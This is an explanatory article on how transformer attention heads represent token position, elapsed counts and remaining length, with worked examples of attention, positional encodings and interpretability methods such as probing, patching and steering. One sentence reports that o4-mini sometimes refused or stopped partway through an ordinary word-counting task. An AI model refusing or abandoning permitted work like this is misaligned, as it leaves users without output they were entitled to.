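# How transformer attention heads encode position and remaining distance

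## What attention heads do and what there is to know about position

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost every large language model. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens and converts each one to a whole number. The transformer outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, the system picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again. Attention heads are the units inside the network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

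Many texts have to end at a particular length, such as a ten-word sentence a user asks for or a line of plain text that has to break before the margin. Language models handle many of these cases, so something inside them tracks the current position in the text and how much is left. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify this mechanism by reverse-engineering the computations of trained networks.

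### One attention head, step by step

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first transformer, a translation system. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rewrote the transformer's attention computation in an equivalent form that is easier to analyze, and interpretability researchers now mostly use the paper's terms.

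The network first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It is the initial value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

A transformer layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network works on each position separately, so only the heads can move information between positions. The model therefore needs attention to compute any count that depends on earlier tokens, such as the number of characters since the last line break.

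A head multiplies the stream vector $x_i$ at position $i$ by three learned matrices. The results are a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The query at the current token, matched against the keys of the tokens up to that point, sets where the head attends. The values set what it carries:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})} \;\; (j \le i), \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

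Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, and $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix that maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. The exponentiate-and-divide step is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so without this division a typical score with 64 entries would be around 8 in size. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the softmax hardly responds to small changes when scores are this large, which would slow learning.

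Take the three tokens "The", "cat" and "sat", and a head whose keys have four entries, so that $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$. Let the query at "sat" be (1, 2, 0, 1). With invented keys and values, the computation runs as follows:

| Source token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 0) |
| cat | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (0, 1) |
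| sat | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |

The exponentials of 1, 2 and 0 are 2.72, 7.39 and 1.00, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the weights. The weighted sum of the values is (0.33, 0.76). The head multiplies this by $W_O$ and adds the result to the stream at "sat". If the value at "cat" were (0, 0.01), the head would still place two thirds of its attention there but take almost nothing from it, so a map of attention weights can mislead about what a head contributes. The weights must add up to 1 even when no key matches well, and many heads then put most of their weight on an attention sink, often the first token.

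The sums in the formula stop at $i$ because of the causal mask, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The network sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, and the exponential of minus infinity is zero. If the scaled scores at "cat" were 1 for "The", 1 for "cat" and 5 for "sat", then "sat" would get 96% of the weight without the mask. The mask reduces that to zero, so "The" and "cat" get half each. Training depends on this rule because the network processes a whole document at once and has to predict each token from only the tokens before it.

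This calculation doesn't depend on word order. If "The" and "cat" swap places but keep their keys and values, "sat" still receives (0.33, 0.76). Vaswani and colleagues therefore had to add position information separately, with positional encodings.

Elhage and colleagues noticed that the four matrices only act in pairs. Apart from the scaling, the score between two tokens is $x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j$, so the product $W_Q^T W_K$, called the QK circuit, alone determines where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$, called the OV circuit, determines what the head writes once it attends somewhere. Researchers can record a head's attention weights on a first run, freeze them, and study on a second run what the OV circuit does with them. For a head that attends to line breaks, they can therefore study how it finds the line break separately from what it copies from there.

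From the second layer on, the vectors a head compares already contain the output of earlier heads. One head can help write a character count into the residual stream, and the QK circuit of a later head can match that count against a line width stored at another token. So a head can be sensitive to distance even when its own positional encoding contributes little.

The original transformer had six layers in each of its two halves, with eight heads per attention layer. Each head worked with vectors of 64 entries, and the stream had 512. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up. Researchers name heads by layer and number, so L18H24 is head 24 in layer 18. That head belongs to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) traces how this model ends a text on target. To save memory, the model uses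 grouped-query attention, in which each group of eight heads shares one set of keys and values but each head has its own queries.

### Four quantities

"Position" can mean at least four different quantities, and a head that tracks one may not track the others. Wrapped text shows the differences. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines, and one of its illustrations is the Gettysburg Address wrapped to 40 characters. The first line is "Four score and seven years ago our" and the second is "fathers brought forth on this continent,". The table gives the four quantities at the word "forth", assuming a simple tokenizer that treats each word, comma and line break as one token.

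| Quantity at "forth" | Tokens | Words | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute position in the text | 11 | 10 | 56 |
| Relative offset from "score" | 9 | 8 | 46 |
| Elapsed count since the line break | 3 | 3 | 21 |
| Remaining distance to the end of the line | 4 | 3 | 19 |

A token's absolute position is its place in the text, counted from the start. A relative offset is the distance between two tokens. *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) illustrates the difference with "The cat chased the dog" and "Suddenly, the cat chased the dog". The extra word shifts the absolute position of every word after it but doesn't change the offset between "cat" and "dog", which is what matters for who chased whom. *Set-LLM* (2025) describes the difference formally. The attention score depends on both positions $i$ and $j$ with absolute encodings, but only on $i - j$ with relative encodings, where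 adding the same number to both positions doesn't change the score.

The elapsed count is how much text has passed since a starting point, here the line break. In tokens, it is the relative offset from the line break, but a head has to find the line break first, and the count restarts on every line. In characters, it is the sum of the lengths of the tokens in between, rather than a difference between token positions. "Fathers" adds 7, "brought" with its space adds 8, and "forth" with its space adds 6.

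Remaining distance is the target length minus the elapsed count, so 40 − 21 = 19 characters. The other two entries in that row depend on the text that follows, because 19 characters could hold one long word, three words, or six short ones. Here, Lincoln's text filled them with three words and a comma.

### Tokens do not come labelled with their length

A network takes in tokens, but people set lengths in words and characters. Common rules of thumb put a token at about four characters or three quarters of a word. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) tested these rules with ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text, from essays to emojis and the digits of pi, and found them too simple. For most tokenizers, characters per token varied nearly tenfold, from a low for emojis to a high for essays or code. Some tokenizers averaged about 0.6 words per token on the 10,000 most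 frequent English words, but the average fell to between 0.35 and 0.45 on words drawn at random from a dictionary database. The word "antidisestablishmentarianism" is four tokens in one model family and nine in another.

The larger difficulty is that a token reaches the network as a number, and the network can't work out from the number for " brought" that the token is eight characters long. Models still learn some information about the characters in their tokens. In *Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021), a probe (a small model that reads information out of a network's internal vectors) learned to spell tokens from their embeddings, the vectors the network first looks up, with some success. Hiraoka and Okazaki (2024), in *Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models on Surface Information of Tokens*, trained a similar probe to predict a token's length in characters. Its rounded predictions scored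 75% on F1, a measure close to accuracy, for the embeddings of LLaMA2-7B, against 27% for Word2Vec, a much older method. For whole words, which may span several tokens, the LLaMA2-7B score was 52%.

Part of this knowledge comes from patterns in how words are used and split into tokens. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, point out that short words tend to be frequent function words and long ones rarer content words, so a token's length correlates with how people use it. They also trained a small model on text with every letter replaced at random. A classifier could still tell from the embeddings whether a token contained a given letter 58% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. This advantage vanished when they made every whole word a token. How words are split into tokens affects which tokens can follow each other, and the model learns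 those patterns.

A model that counts characters has to learn the length of each token separately and add those lengths up, so an error in any of them carries into the total.

### Why remaining distance is the hardest of the four

Absolute position, relative offset and elapsed count all concern tokens already in the context, where a head can attend to them. Remaining distance concerns later tokens, which the causal mask hides during training and which do not yet exist during generation. A model must therefore either subtract the elapsed count from a target length or estimate from the content how much is still to come.

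To find the remaining distance by subtraction, a model needs a target length. Sometimes the prompt states one, as when Dunefsky and colleagues asked Llama for a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". Often the text only implies it. Gurnee and colleagues note that each line break sets two bounds on the line width, because the last word fitted and the next one did not. In the Gettysburg example, the first line has 34 characters and adding "fathers" would have made 42, so the width is between 34 and 41. A reader who has reached "forth" can therefore infer only that between 13 and 20 characters remain. The 19 in the table assumes knowledge of the wrapping rule. The end of the second line narrows the width to 40 or 41. Claude 3.5 Haiku does about as well as this arithmetic would suggest. For widths from 15 to 150 characters, it predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability by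 the third line. Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how fully it uses the two bounds.

Engineers who wanted exact output lengths have often computed the remaining length outside the network and supplied it as an input. *Positional Encoding to Control Output Sequence Length* (2019) replaces the usual position signal, which counts up from the start, with one that depends on the remaining length. *Controlling the Output Length of Neural Machine Translation* (2019) also uses the remaining length but measures it in characters, although the translation system writes in tokens. Ordinary code subtracts the total character count of all preceding tokens from the target length and passes the result to the network, so the network never has to learn how long a token is.

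Botcazou, Amghar and colleagues (2025), in *Progress Ratio Embeddings*, fine-tuned BART, a model with about 400 million parameters, to summarise news articles. When the model received a countdown of the tokens left, its summaries missed the target length by 1.6 tokens on average, compared with 19.2 for the plain model. The plain model never received the target, so the gap is little evidence of how well a network counts by itself. The countdown also became much less reliable for targets above 350 tokens, beyond the lengths common in training. Replacing it with a signal for the fraction of the text already written cut the average error to 0.5 tokens.

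A model can also write the remaining distance into the text itself. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, told models to print a descending number before every word, for targets of 1 to 1,000 words. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, hit the exact word count 94.2% of the time, up from 1.9% with a plain request. With the numbers printed, a head can read the remaining distance from an earlier token. The result does not establish Xie and Lee's conclusion that models cannot reliably keep a count internally. The markers replace the counting, the subtraction and the decision to stop all at once, so the experiment cannot show which of them was failing. The method also did not help every model. The average relative error of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, rose from 4% to 48%, partly because it sometimes refused or broke off after the first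 few markers.

Most answers have no target length, so the model can only estimate how much is left. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) defines the remaining distance at token $t$ of an answer as $r_t = T - t$, where $T$ is the position of the token that ends it. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so $T$ varies between runs of the same prompt. When Merzouk and colleagues drew ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of a set of school maths problems, an answer's length differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. An estimate made before the first word can hardly be more accurate than that, however well the model counts.

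## How position and distance are measured inside an attention head

The simplest record of what a head does is its attention pattern, the full table of its attention weights, though this leaves out the value vectors. Researchers run the model on a text, save the weights and look for regularities, such as high weights on every line break.

### From attention weights to output norms

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, introduced norm-based analysis, which takes weights and values into account together. It starts from the formula for a head's output. Since $v_j = W_V x_j$, and multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term, $W_O$ can move inside the sum:

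$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$$

The output is now a sum with one vector per source token. The length of each vector is the attention-output norm:

$$\| A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j \| = A_{ij}\, \| W_O W_V x_j \|$$

Suppose a head near the end of a line puts 80% of its attention on the first token of the text and 15% on the last line break, with these invented vectors:

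| Source token | Weight | $W_O W_V x_j$ | Length of that vector | Attention-output norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.80 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Line break | 0.15 | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.75 |

The first token matters about five times as much as the line break when measured by weight, but only about one-ninth as much when measured by norm.

Kobayashi and colleagues found this kind of reversal in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. Earlier work had shown that BERT's heads attend heavily to the separator token between passages, yet changing those weights barely affected its predictions. This is because the more attention a separator received, the smaller its vector's norm tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was only −0.06 for ordinary words, so the problem is worst for special tokens and punctuation.

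Models that generate text behave similarly. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that in Llama-3-8B, the value vectors of the first token, the usual attention sink, are far smaller than those of other tokens. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in which the start token's value vector is already close to zero in the model's first layer. But some sinks have large value vectors, and *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these can dominate a head's output at many positions, so researchers have to measure the value vector's norm in each case.

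The norm helps find heads that track distance. Dunefsky and colleagues found Llama's countdown heads by plotting the norm from one prompt token to all later tokens. However, the norm ignores direction, so the contributions (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both have norm 5 even though they cancel when added. It also doesn't show whether a later layer uses the output. Gurnee and colleagues used a narrower version that measures only the part of a head's output lying along directions that encode the characters remaining.

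Studying one head at a time also has limits. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer, built from many small features that could each draw on several heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They consider this preliminary evidence that models spread one attention behaviour over several heads. They also note that most of their methods can't explain why a head attends where it does.

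### Probes and their controls

To train a probe, researchers collect activations from many tokens and label each with the true value of some quantity, such as the number of characters since the last line break. A linear probe predicts this value as $\hat{y} = w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the activation and $w$ and $b$ are chosen in training to minimize the squared error. A common score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for.

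Gurnee and colleagues predicted the character count from Claude 3.5 Haiku's residual stream after layer 1 with a linear fit, and got an $R^2$ of 0.985. They also found that the average activations follow a curve as the count increases. A linear fit can work well on a curve that keeps advancing in one direction, so the high $R^2$ doesn't mean that the model stores the count along a straight line.

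A probe may also learn shortcuts from its training data. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, probed three open models for how deeply a token is nested in brackets. The probes were at least 99% accurate on the training tokens but 53–57% accurate on new ones, compared with about 9% for guessing. They suspect the probes had learned which bracket characters tend to appear at which depth.

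Even high accuracy on new text can reflect what the probe has learned more than what the network encodes. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every distinct word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels follow no rule, so the probe has to memorise them. The gap between accuracy on the real task and on this control task is the probe's selectivity. On parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its slightly higher accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about the network.

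*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain the random labels used in control tasks. Its own probe scored 74.48% on one such task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. If a vector clearly encodes which word it belongs to, random word labels are easy to learn from it, so a high control score is not always due to the probe.

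For counts, a control that compares errors is more natural. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the target values ten times, trains a probe on each shuffled set and computes

$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{probe error}}{\text{average control error}}$$

If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, always guessing the average would give a typical error of about 43 characters. Compared with a control that did no better, a probe with an error of 5 characters would have an error reduction of about 0.88.

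Remaining distance needs a stricter control because, if every line has the same length, a probe can predict it perfectly from the elapsed count alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem. Its probes predict whether patching in a given state from a model's written reasoning will succeed, and earlier states succeed more often. One control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, so that position can't help distinguish them. All 50 main probes still outperform this control. A study of remaining distance could use lines of different widths and shuffle the targets among tokens with the same elapsed count.

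*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends also running the whole analysis on a network with random weights. Probes have recovered information with high accuracy from such networks. This check matters especially for position, because a randomly initialised network that adds positional encodings to its input still has position in its residual stream.

### Comparing and plotting averages

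Researchers can also average the activations of all tokens with a count of 10, then those with a count of 11, and so on. If each count occurs in varied text, most of the influence of particular words averages out. Cosine similarity then measures how closely two averages $u$ and $v$ point in the same direction:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

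Raw averages tend to look alike because activations share a large common part. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, separate that part out. They write the activation at position $t$ of text $c$ as

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\text{pos}_t$ is what position adds on average, $\text{ctx}_c$ is what the text adds on average, and the last term is the remainder. A large component shared by two averages can hide the difference between them when they are compared by cosine similarity. For example, if the averages for two counts are (10, 1) and (10, −1), their cosine similarity is 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1.

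Dunefsky and colleagues centred keys and queries separately before comparing them. Subtracting the mean key doesn't affect where a head attends, because it shifts every score from a given query by the same amount, which the softmax cancels out. Subtracting the mean query can remove a real preference for certain keys that is common to all queries. Cosine similarity also discards vector magnitudes, which affect attention scores. A centred similarity map can therefore show that positions match lengths without predicting the exact attention weights.

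Principal component analysis (PCA) plots the same averages. It centres them, finds the direction along which they vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. It gives each average's coordinates along these directions and the share of variation each direction accounts for. Gurnee and colleagues applied PCA to 150 averages, one per character count, and the top six directions accounted for 95% of the variation. The count manifold is the curve through these points. A smooth curve by itself is weak evidence of a special mechanism, since Song and Zhong proved that smoothly changing similarities between positions are enough to produce a smooth, low-dimensional curve.

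A sparse dictionary is a separate model trained to rebuild each activation from a few features, which are learned directions drawn from a very large set. A feature's tuning curve is its average activation at each value of a quantity. Gurnee and colleagues found one feature active at character counts of about 35–55 and another at 45–65, so together they locate the count more precisely than either alone. Bassi and Tomar call a feature selective if its peak is more than three times its mean.

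A feature dictionary can reveal quantities that researchers hadn't thought to probe for. Gurnee and colleagues began with probes and patching and made little progress, partly because they probed for a mixture of token position and line width that the model doesn't represent cleanly. Features helped them separate the two. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work that found apparently interpretable features in random transformers, so researchers still need to test whether the model uses a feature, even if its tuning curve is neat.

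### Scoring how a head rearranges a count

Bassi and Tomar also measure what a head's query matrix does to a count manifold. They take the average activation $\bar{h}_v$ for each value $v$ and multiply it by the matrix to get $\bar{q}_v = W_Q \bar{h}_v$. Three scores describe the result:

- **Twist** is $1 - \text{corr}(d_{\text{resid}}, d_Q)$. The two lists hold the distances between every pair of averages before and after the multiplication, and corr is the ordinary correlation. A score near 0 means that the relative distances survive.
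- **Alignment** is the share of variation among the $\bar{q}_v$ that lies along their first principal component. A score of 1 means that they fall on a straight line.
- **Ordinality** is the absolute rank correlation between $v$ and the coordinate of $\bar{q}_v$ on that component. A score of 1 means that the values appear in order.

For example, the averages for four counts could zigzag through the points (0, 0), (4, 1), (0, 2) and (4, 3). Head A keeps only the second coordinate, and head B keeps only the first.

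| Head | Counts 1 to 4 become | Twist | Alignment | Ordinality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.05 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0, 4, 0, 4 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.45 |

Head A has a high twist because it removes the zigzag, which leaves the counts in perfect order. Head B has almost no twist, yet it can't distinguish 1 from 3. A high twist alone is therefore not evidence of counting, so Bassi and Tomar use ordinality to separate heads that keep the order from heads that scramble it. In Qwen3-4B, they found heads of both kinds with strong twisting.

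The name "twist" is slightly misleading, because a pure rotation leaves all distances unchanged and so gets a twist of 0. The scores also use only the query side, so they can't show that a head compares a count with a line width, since that comparison needs keys as well.

### Changing an activation and watching the output

Probes, similarities and plots only observe the network. Patching, ablation and steering change an activation during a run to see whether the output changes.

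Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate patching with landmarks. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves one component's activation, and swaps it in while the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model then outputs "Paris", the component matters for recalling the location. To study length, Dunefsky and colleagues patched activations from a prompt with short strings into one with longer strings and recorded where the model predicted the next string would end. They compared this with unpatched runs on both prompts. If the unpatched runs gave a length of 40 for the long-string prompt and 20 for the short-string prompt, a patched result of 21 would mean that the patched activations carried nearly all the length information.

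Ablation deletes a direction $\hat{w}$ of length 1 by replacing an activation $h$ with $h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\hat{w}$. Removing any large part of the residual stream can do damage, so the standard control removes a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much an ablation hurt the prediction of line breaks separately from how much it hurt the prediction of other tokens. They warn that a subspace found with PCA may also carry unrelated features, although they consider this less likely for the character count because the model uses that subspace constantly.

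Steering pushes an activation towards a chosen value. Gurnee and colleagues took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, subtracted the average activation for that count and added the average for another:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

In the steering experiment, researchers varied $c$ and tracked the probability of a line break. Of the three methods, steering tests for a count manifold most directly, because it gives a prediction of how the behaviour should change at each value of $c$.

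### Three cautions

A probe can read information that the model never uses. The usual test is to delete the probe's direction and see whether performance falls, but *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this often fails to remove the information. Suppose a network stores a value $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe reads the value just as well. Performance collapses if the model uses the first copy and doesn't change if it uses the second, so neither result shows whether the model needs $y$. On a bracket-counting task, removing one direction lowered accuracy by nearly a third, although a refitted probe still read the bracket depth perfectly.

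Jiang addresses this by deleting directions until no linear probe beats chance, then comparing the damage with that from deleting random subspaces of equal size. In two pretrained models, this reduced accuracy by a relative 71% and 89%, compared with under 3% for the random subspaces. This method still misses information that a linear probe can't read. Bassi and Tomar's patching experiments don't show whether the model uses the information, because they measured the drop in a probe's accuracy rather than changes in the text the model writes.

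Averages can hide how individual tokens behave. If half the tokens with a count of 20 had activations typical of 10 and the other half had activations typical of 30, their average could still fall in the right place on a smooth curve. Bassi and Tomar acknowledge this limit for both their plots and their twist score. Testing single tokens addresses it. Gurnee and colleagues' probes for the character count had a typical error of 5 on individual tokens, so a token's position on the manifold is fairly informative but imprecise.

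Patching a subspace can also work for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that turns an input $x$ into the hidden values $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Here $h_3$ carries the signal, $h_1$ has no effect on the output, and $h_2$ is always 0. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. The patch appears to have found the signal, but it left $h_3$ unchanged and instead activated $h_2$, a pathway that is dormant in normal use.

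They report the same effect in the feed-forward network of layer 8 in GPT-2 Small, on a task of predicting which of two names comes next. Patching one direction there reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average, while patching the whole component that contains the direction slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that the next matrix ignores and patched along the rest, the effect fell to 13.5%. The same test on a direction in the residual stream reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

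Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as ordinary facts about distributed representations. They argue that even $h_3$ would fail the test, because patching along the remaining part of its direction gives 1.8 instead of 5. But they get 1.8 only by leaving that part at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues' patching formula requires rescaling it to length 1, and then the remaining parts of both $h_3$'s direction and the misleading direction give 5. We can't tell from the toy network whether the test is sound. Wu and colleagues' stronger objection is that the patch in GPT-2 changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they see as a failure to find anything.

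This problem is most likely with directions that researchers optimise to change the output. It is less likely with PCA of averages, because a dormant direction hardly varies with the count and so is unlikely to be among the top components. Random-direction controls don't rule it out, since a random direction would rarely activate the dormant pathway. A better check is to patch the whole component too, and to be suspicious if a small part of it has more effect than the whole.

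### Which tool supports which claim

| Tool | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | The head attends to this token | How much it carries from there |
| Attention-output norm | The head carries a large vector from this token | What the vector encodes and whether later layers use it |
| Linear probe with controls | A simple model can read the quantity here | Whether the network uses it |
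| Centred cosine similarity | Two sets of averages have matching directions | Exact attention weights and single tokens |
| PCA of averages | The averages lie in a few dimensions | How far single tokens stray from the curve |
| Tuning curves | A feature responds to a certain range of counts | Whether the feature affects the output |
| Twist, alignment and ordinality | The query matrix distorts, flattens or keeps the order of a count | Whether the head compares the count with anything |
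| Patching | Swapping this activation is enough to change the behaviour | Whether the same information also exists elsewhere |
| Ablation with a refitted probe | The model needs linearly readable information at this layer | Nonlinear copies and backup pathways |
| Steering along the averages | Moving the represented count shifts the behaviour as predicted | How the model computed the count |

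## Where a head's information about position comes from

Because attention by itself ignores word order, designers add positional encodings. The causal mask also supplies position information, as a side effect.

### Vectors added to the tokens

The original transformer adds a position vector $p_i$ to the embedding $e_i$ of the token at position $i$. Vaswani and colleagues filled these vectors with sines and cosines:

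$$p_{i,2t} = \sin\!\left(\frac{i}{10000^{2t/d}}\right), \qquad p_{i,2t+1} = \cos\!\left(\frac{i}{10000^{2t/d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the width of the residual stream and $t$ numbers the pairs of entries. As position increases, each pair turns like a clock hand at its own speed. GPT-2 and GPT-3 instead learn one vector per position during training, and in GPT-2 these vectors end up along a helix. A model that learns its position vectors this way has none for positions beyond the longest training text.

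To see what a head can do with these vectors, write $M = W_Q^T W_K$ for the QK circuit and expand the score:

$$(e_i + p_i)^T M (e_j + p_j) = e_i^T M e_j + e_i^T M p_j + p_i^T M e_j + p_i^T M p_j$$

The last term doesn't involve the words, so a head can use it to attend to, say, the previous token in any text. If $M$ were the identity, the sinusoidal vectors would make this term a sum of $\cos((i-j)/10000^{2t/d})$ over the sine-cosine pairs, because $\sin a \sin b + \cos a \cos b = \cos(a-b)$, and the term would depend only on the offset. With a trained $M$, it need not depend only on the offset. The position vectors also enter the values, so a head can copy position information from one token to another.

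Other designs adjust the attention scores instead of changing the residual stream. T5, a Google model, adds a learned number for each range of offsets. ALiBi subtracts a penalty proportional to distance. With a slope of 1/2, a token four places back has its score reduced by 2, which divides its weight relative to the current token by $e^2$, or about 7.

### Rotary encoding

Llama, Qwen and Mistral models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced. RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. For vectors with two entries, the rotation matrix at position $i$ is

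$$R(i) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos i\theta & -\sin i\theta \\ \sin i\theta & \cos i\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

The head compares $R(i)q$ with $R(j)k$ instead of $q$ with $k$. Transposing a rotation reverses it, so $R(i)^T = R(-i)$, and the angles of successive rotations add. The score before scaling is therefore

$$(R(i)q)^T (R(j)k) = q^T R(i)^T R(j)\, k = q^T R(j-i)\, k$$

The positions $i$ and $j$ now appear only as a difference. Suppose $\theta$ is 30° and the unrotated query and key are both (1, 0). With the query at position 5 and the key at position 3, RoPE rotates them by 150° and 90°, and their dot product is cos 60° = 0.5. At positions 105 and 103 the angle between them is still 60°, so the score doesn't change.

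A single angle can't distinguish all distances, because a rotation of 30° per token repeats every 12 tokens. Su and colleagues therefore split longer queries and keys into pairs of entries and rotate pair $m$ by $\theta_m = 10000^{-2(m-1)/d_k}$ radians per token. With 64 entries, the fastest pair completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 47,000. Individual heads use particular speeds.

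Su and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the score. The bound tends to fall with distance, but a particular head can still score a distant token higher than a nearby one. In the 30° example, if the unrotated key points 60° ahead of the query, the score is highest two tokens back.

RoPE rotates queries and keys but not values, so a head can attend to tokens based on their offset without writing anything about that offset into the residual stream. If all the input tokens are identical, their values are equal, and since the attention weights add up to 1, the head's output is the same at every position, whatever the weights are. *StableMask* (2024) reports that models with only relative encodings performed poorly on tasks designed to require absolute position. The causal mask provides more information about position in ordinary text, however, which has varied tokens and often a special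 start token.

### Models with no positional encoding

*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) compares models trained with and without positional encodings. It measures them by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. At 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity was 12.51 with ALiBi, 13.05 with learned position vectors and 13.10 with no encoding, so the model without encodings clearly had some other source of positional information.

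To find out what the model used in place of position vectors, Haviv and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to predict a token's position, from 0 to 1,023. At the input, the probe did no better than chance. Within four layers the activations carried clear position information, and by the middle layer the probe was about as accurate as on the model with learned position vectors. The probe had a hidden layer and no control task, so it might have learned to compute position itself, but its failure at the input makes this unlikely. Shuffling the preceding tokens raised the model's average loss from about 4 to about 11. This shows that the model depends on word order, but not that it uses absolute position, because shuffling also breaks up local phrases.

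Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the causal mask lets a model count how many tokens it can see. To test this, they trained models without a causal mask, which see text in both directions and fill in missing words. Perplexity was 147 without a positional encoding and about 4 with one.

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that this kind of counting is possible in a single layer. Number the tokens from 0, and take a head whose keys are all identical. Every visible token then has the same score, and the query at position $i$ sees $i+1$ tokens, so each receives a weight of $1/(i+1)$. Let the value be 1 for the start token and 0 for every other token. The head's output is

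$$\frac{1}{i+1} \cdot 1 + \frac{i}{i+1} \cdot 0 = \frac{1}{i+1}$$

| Position $i$ | Visible tokens | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.091 |
| 99 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.0099 |

The feed-forward network can convert this output to $i$. The conversion gets harder at later positions, because the output changes by 0.009 between positions 9 and 10 but by only 0.0001 between positions 99 and 100. Haviv and colleagues' probe also became less precise further into the text.

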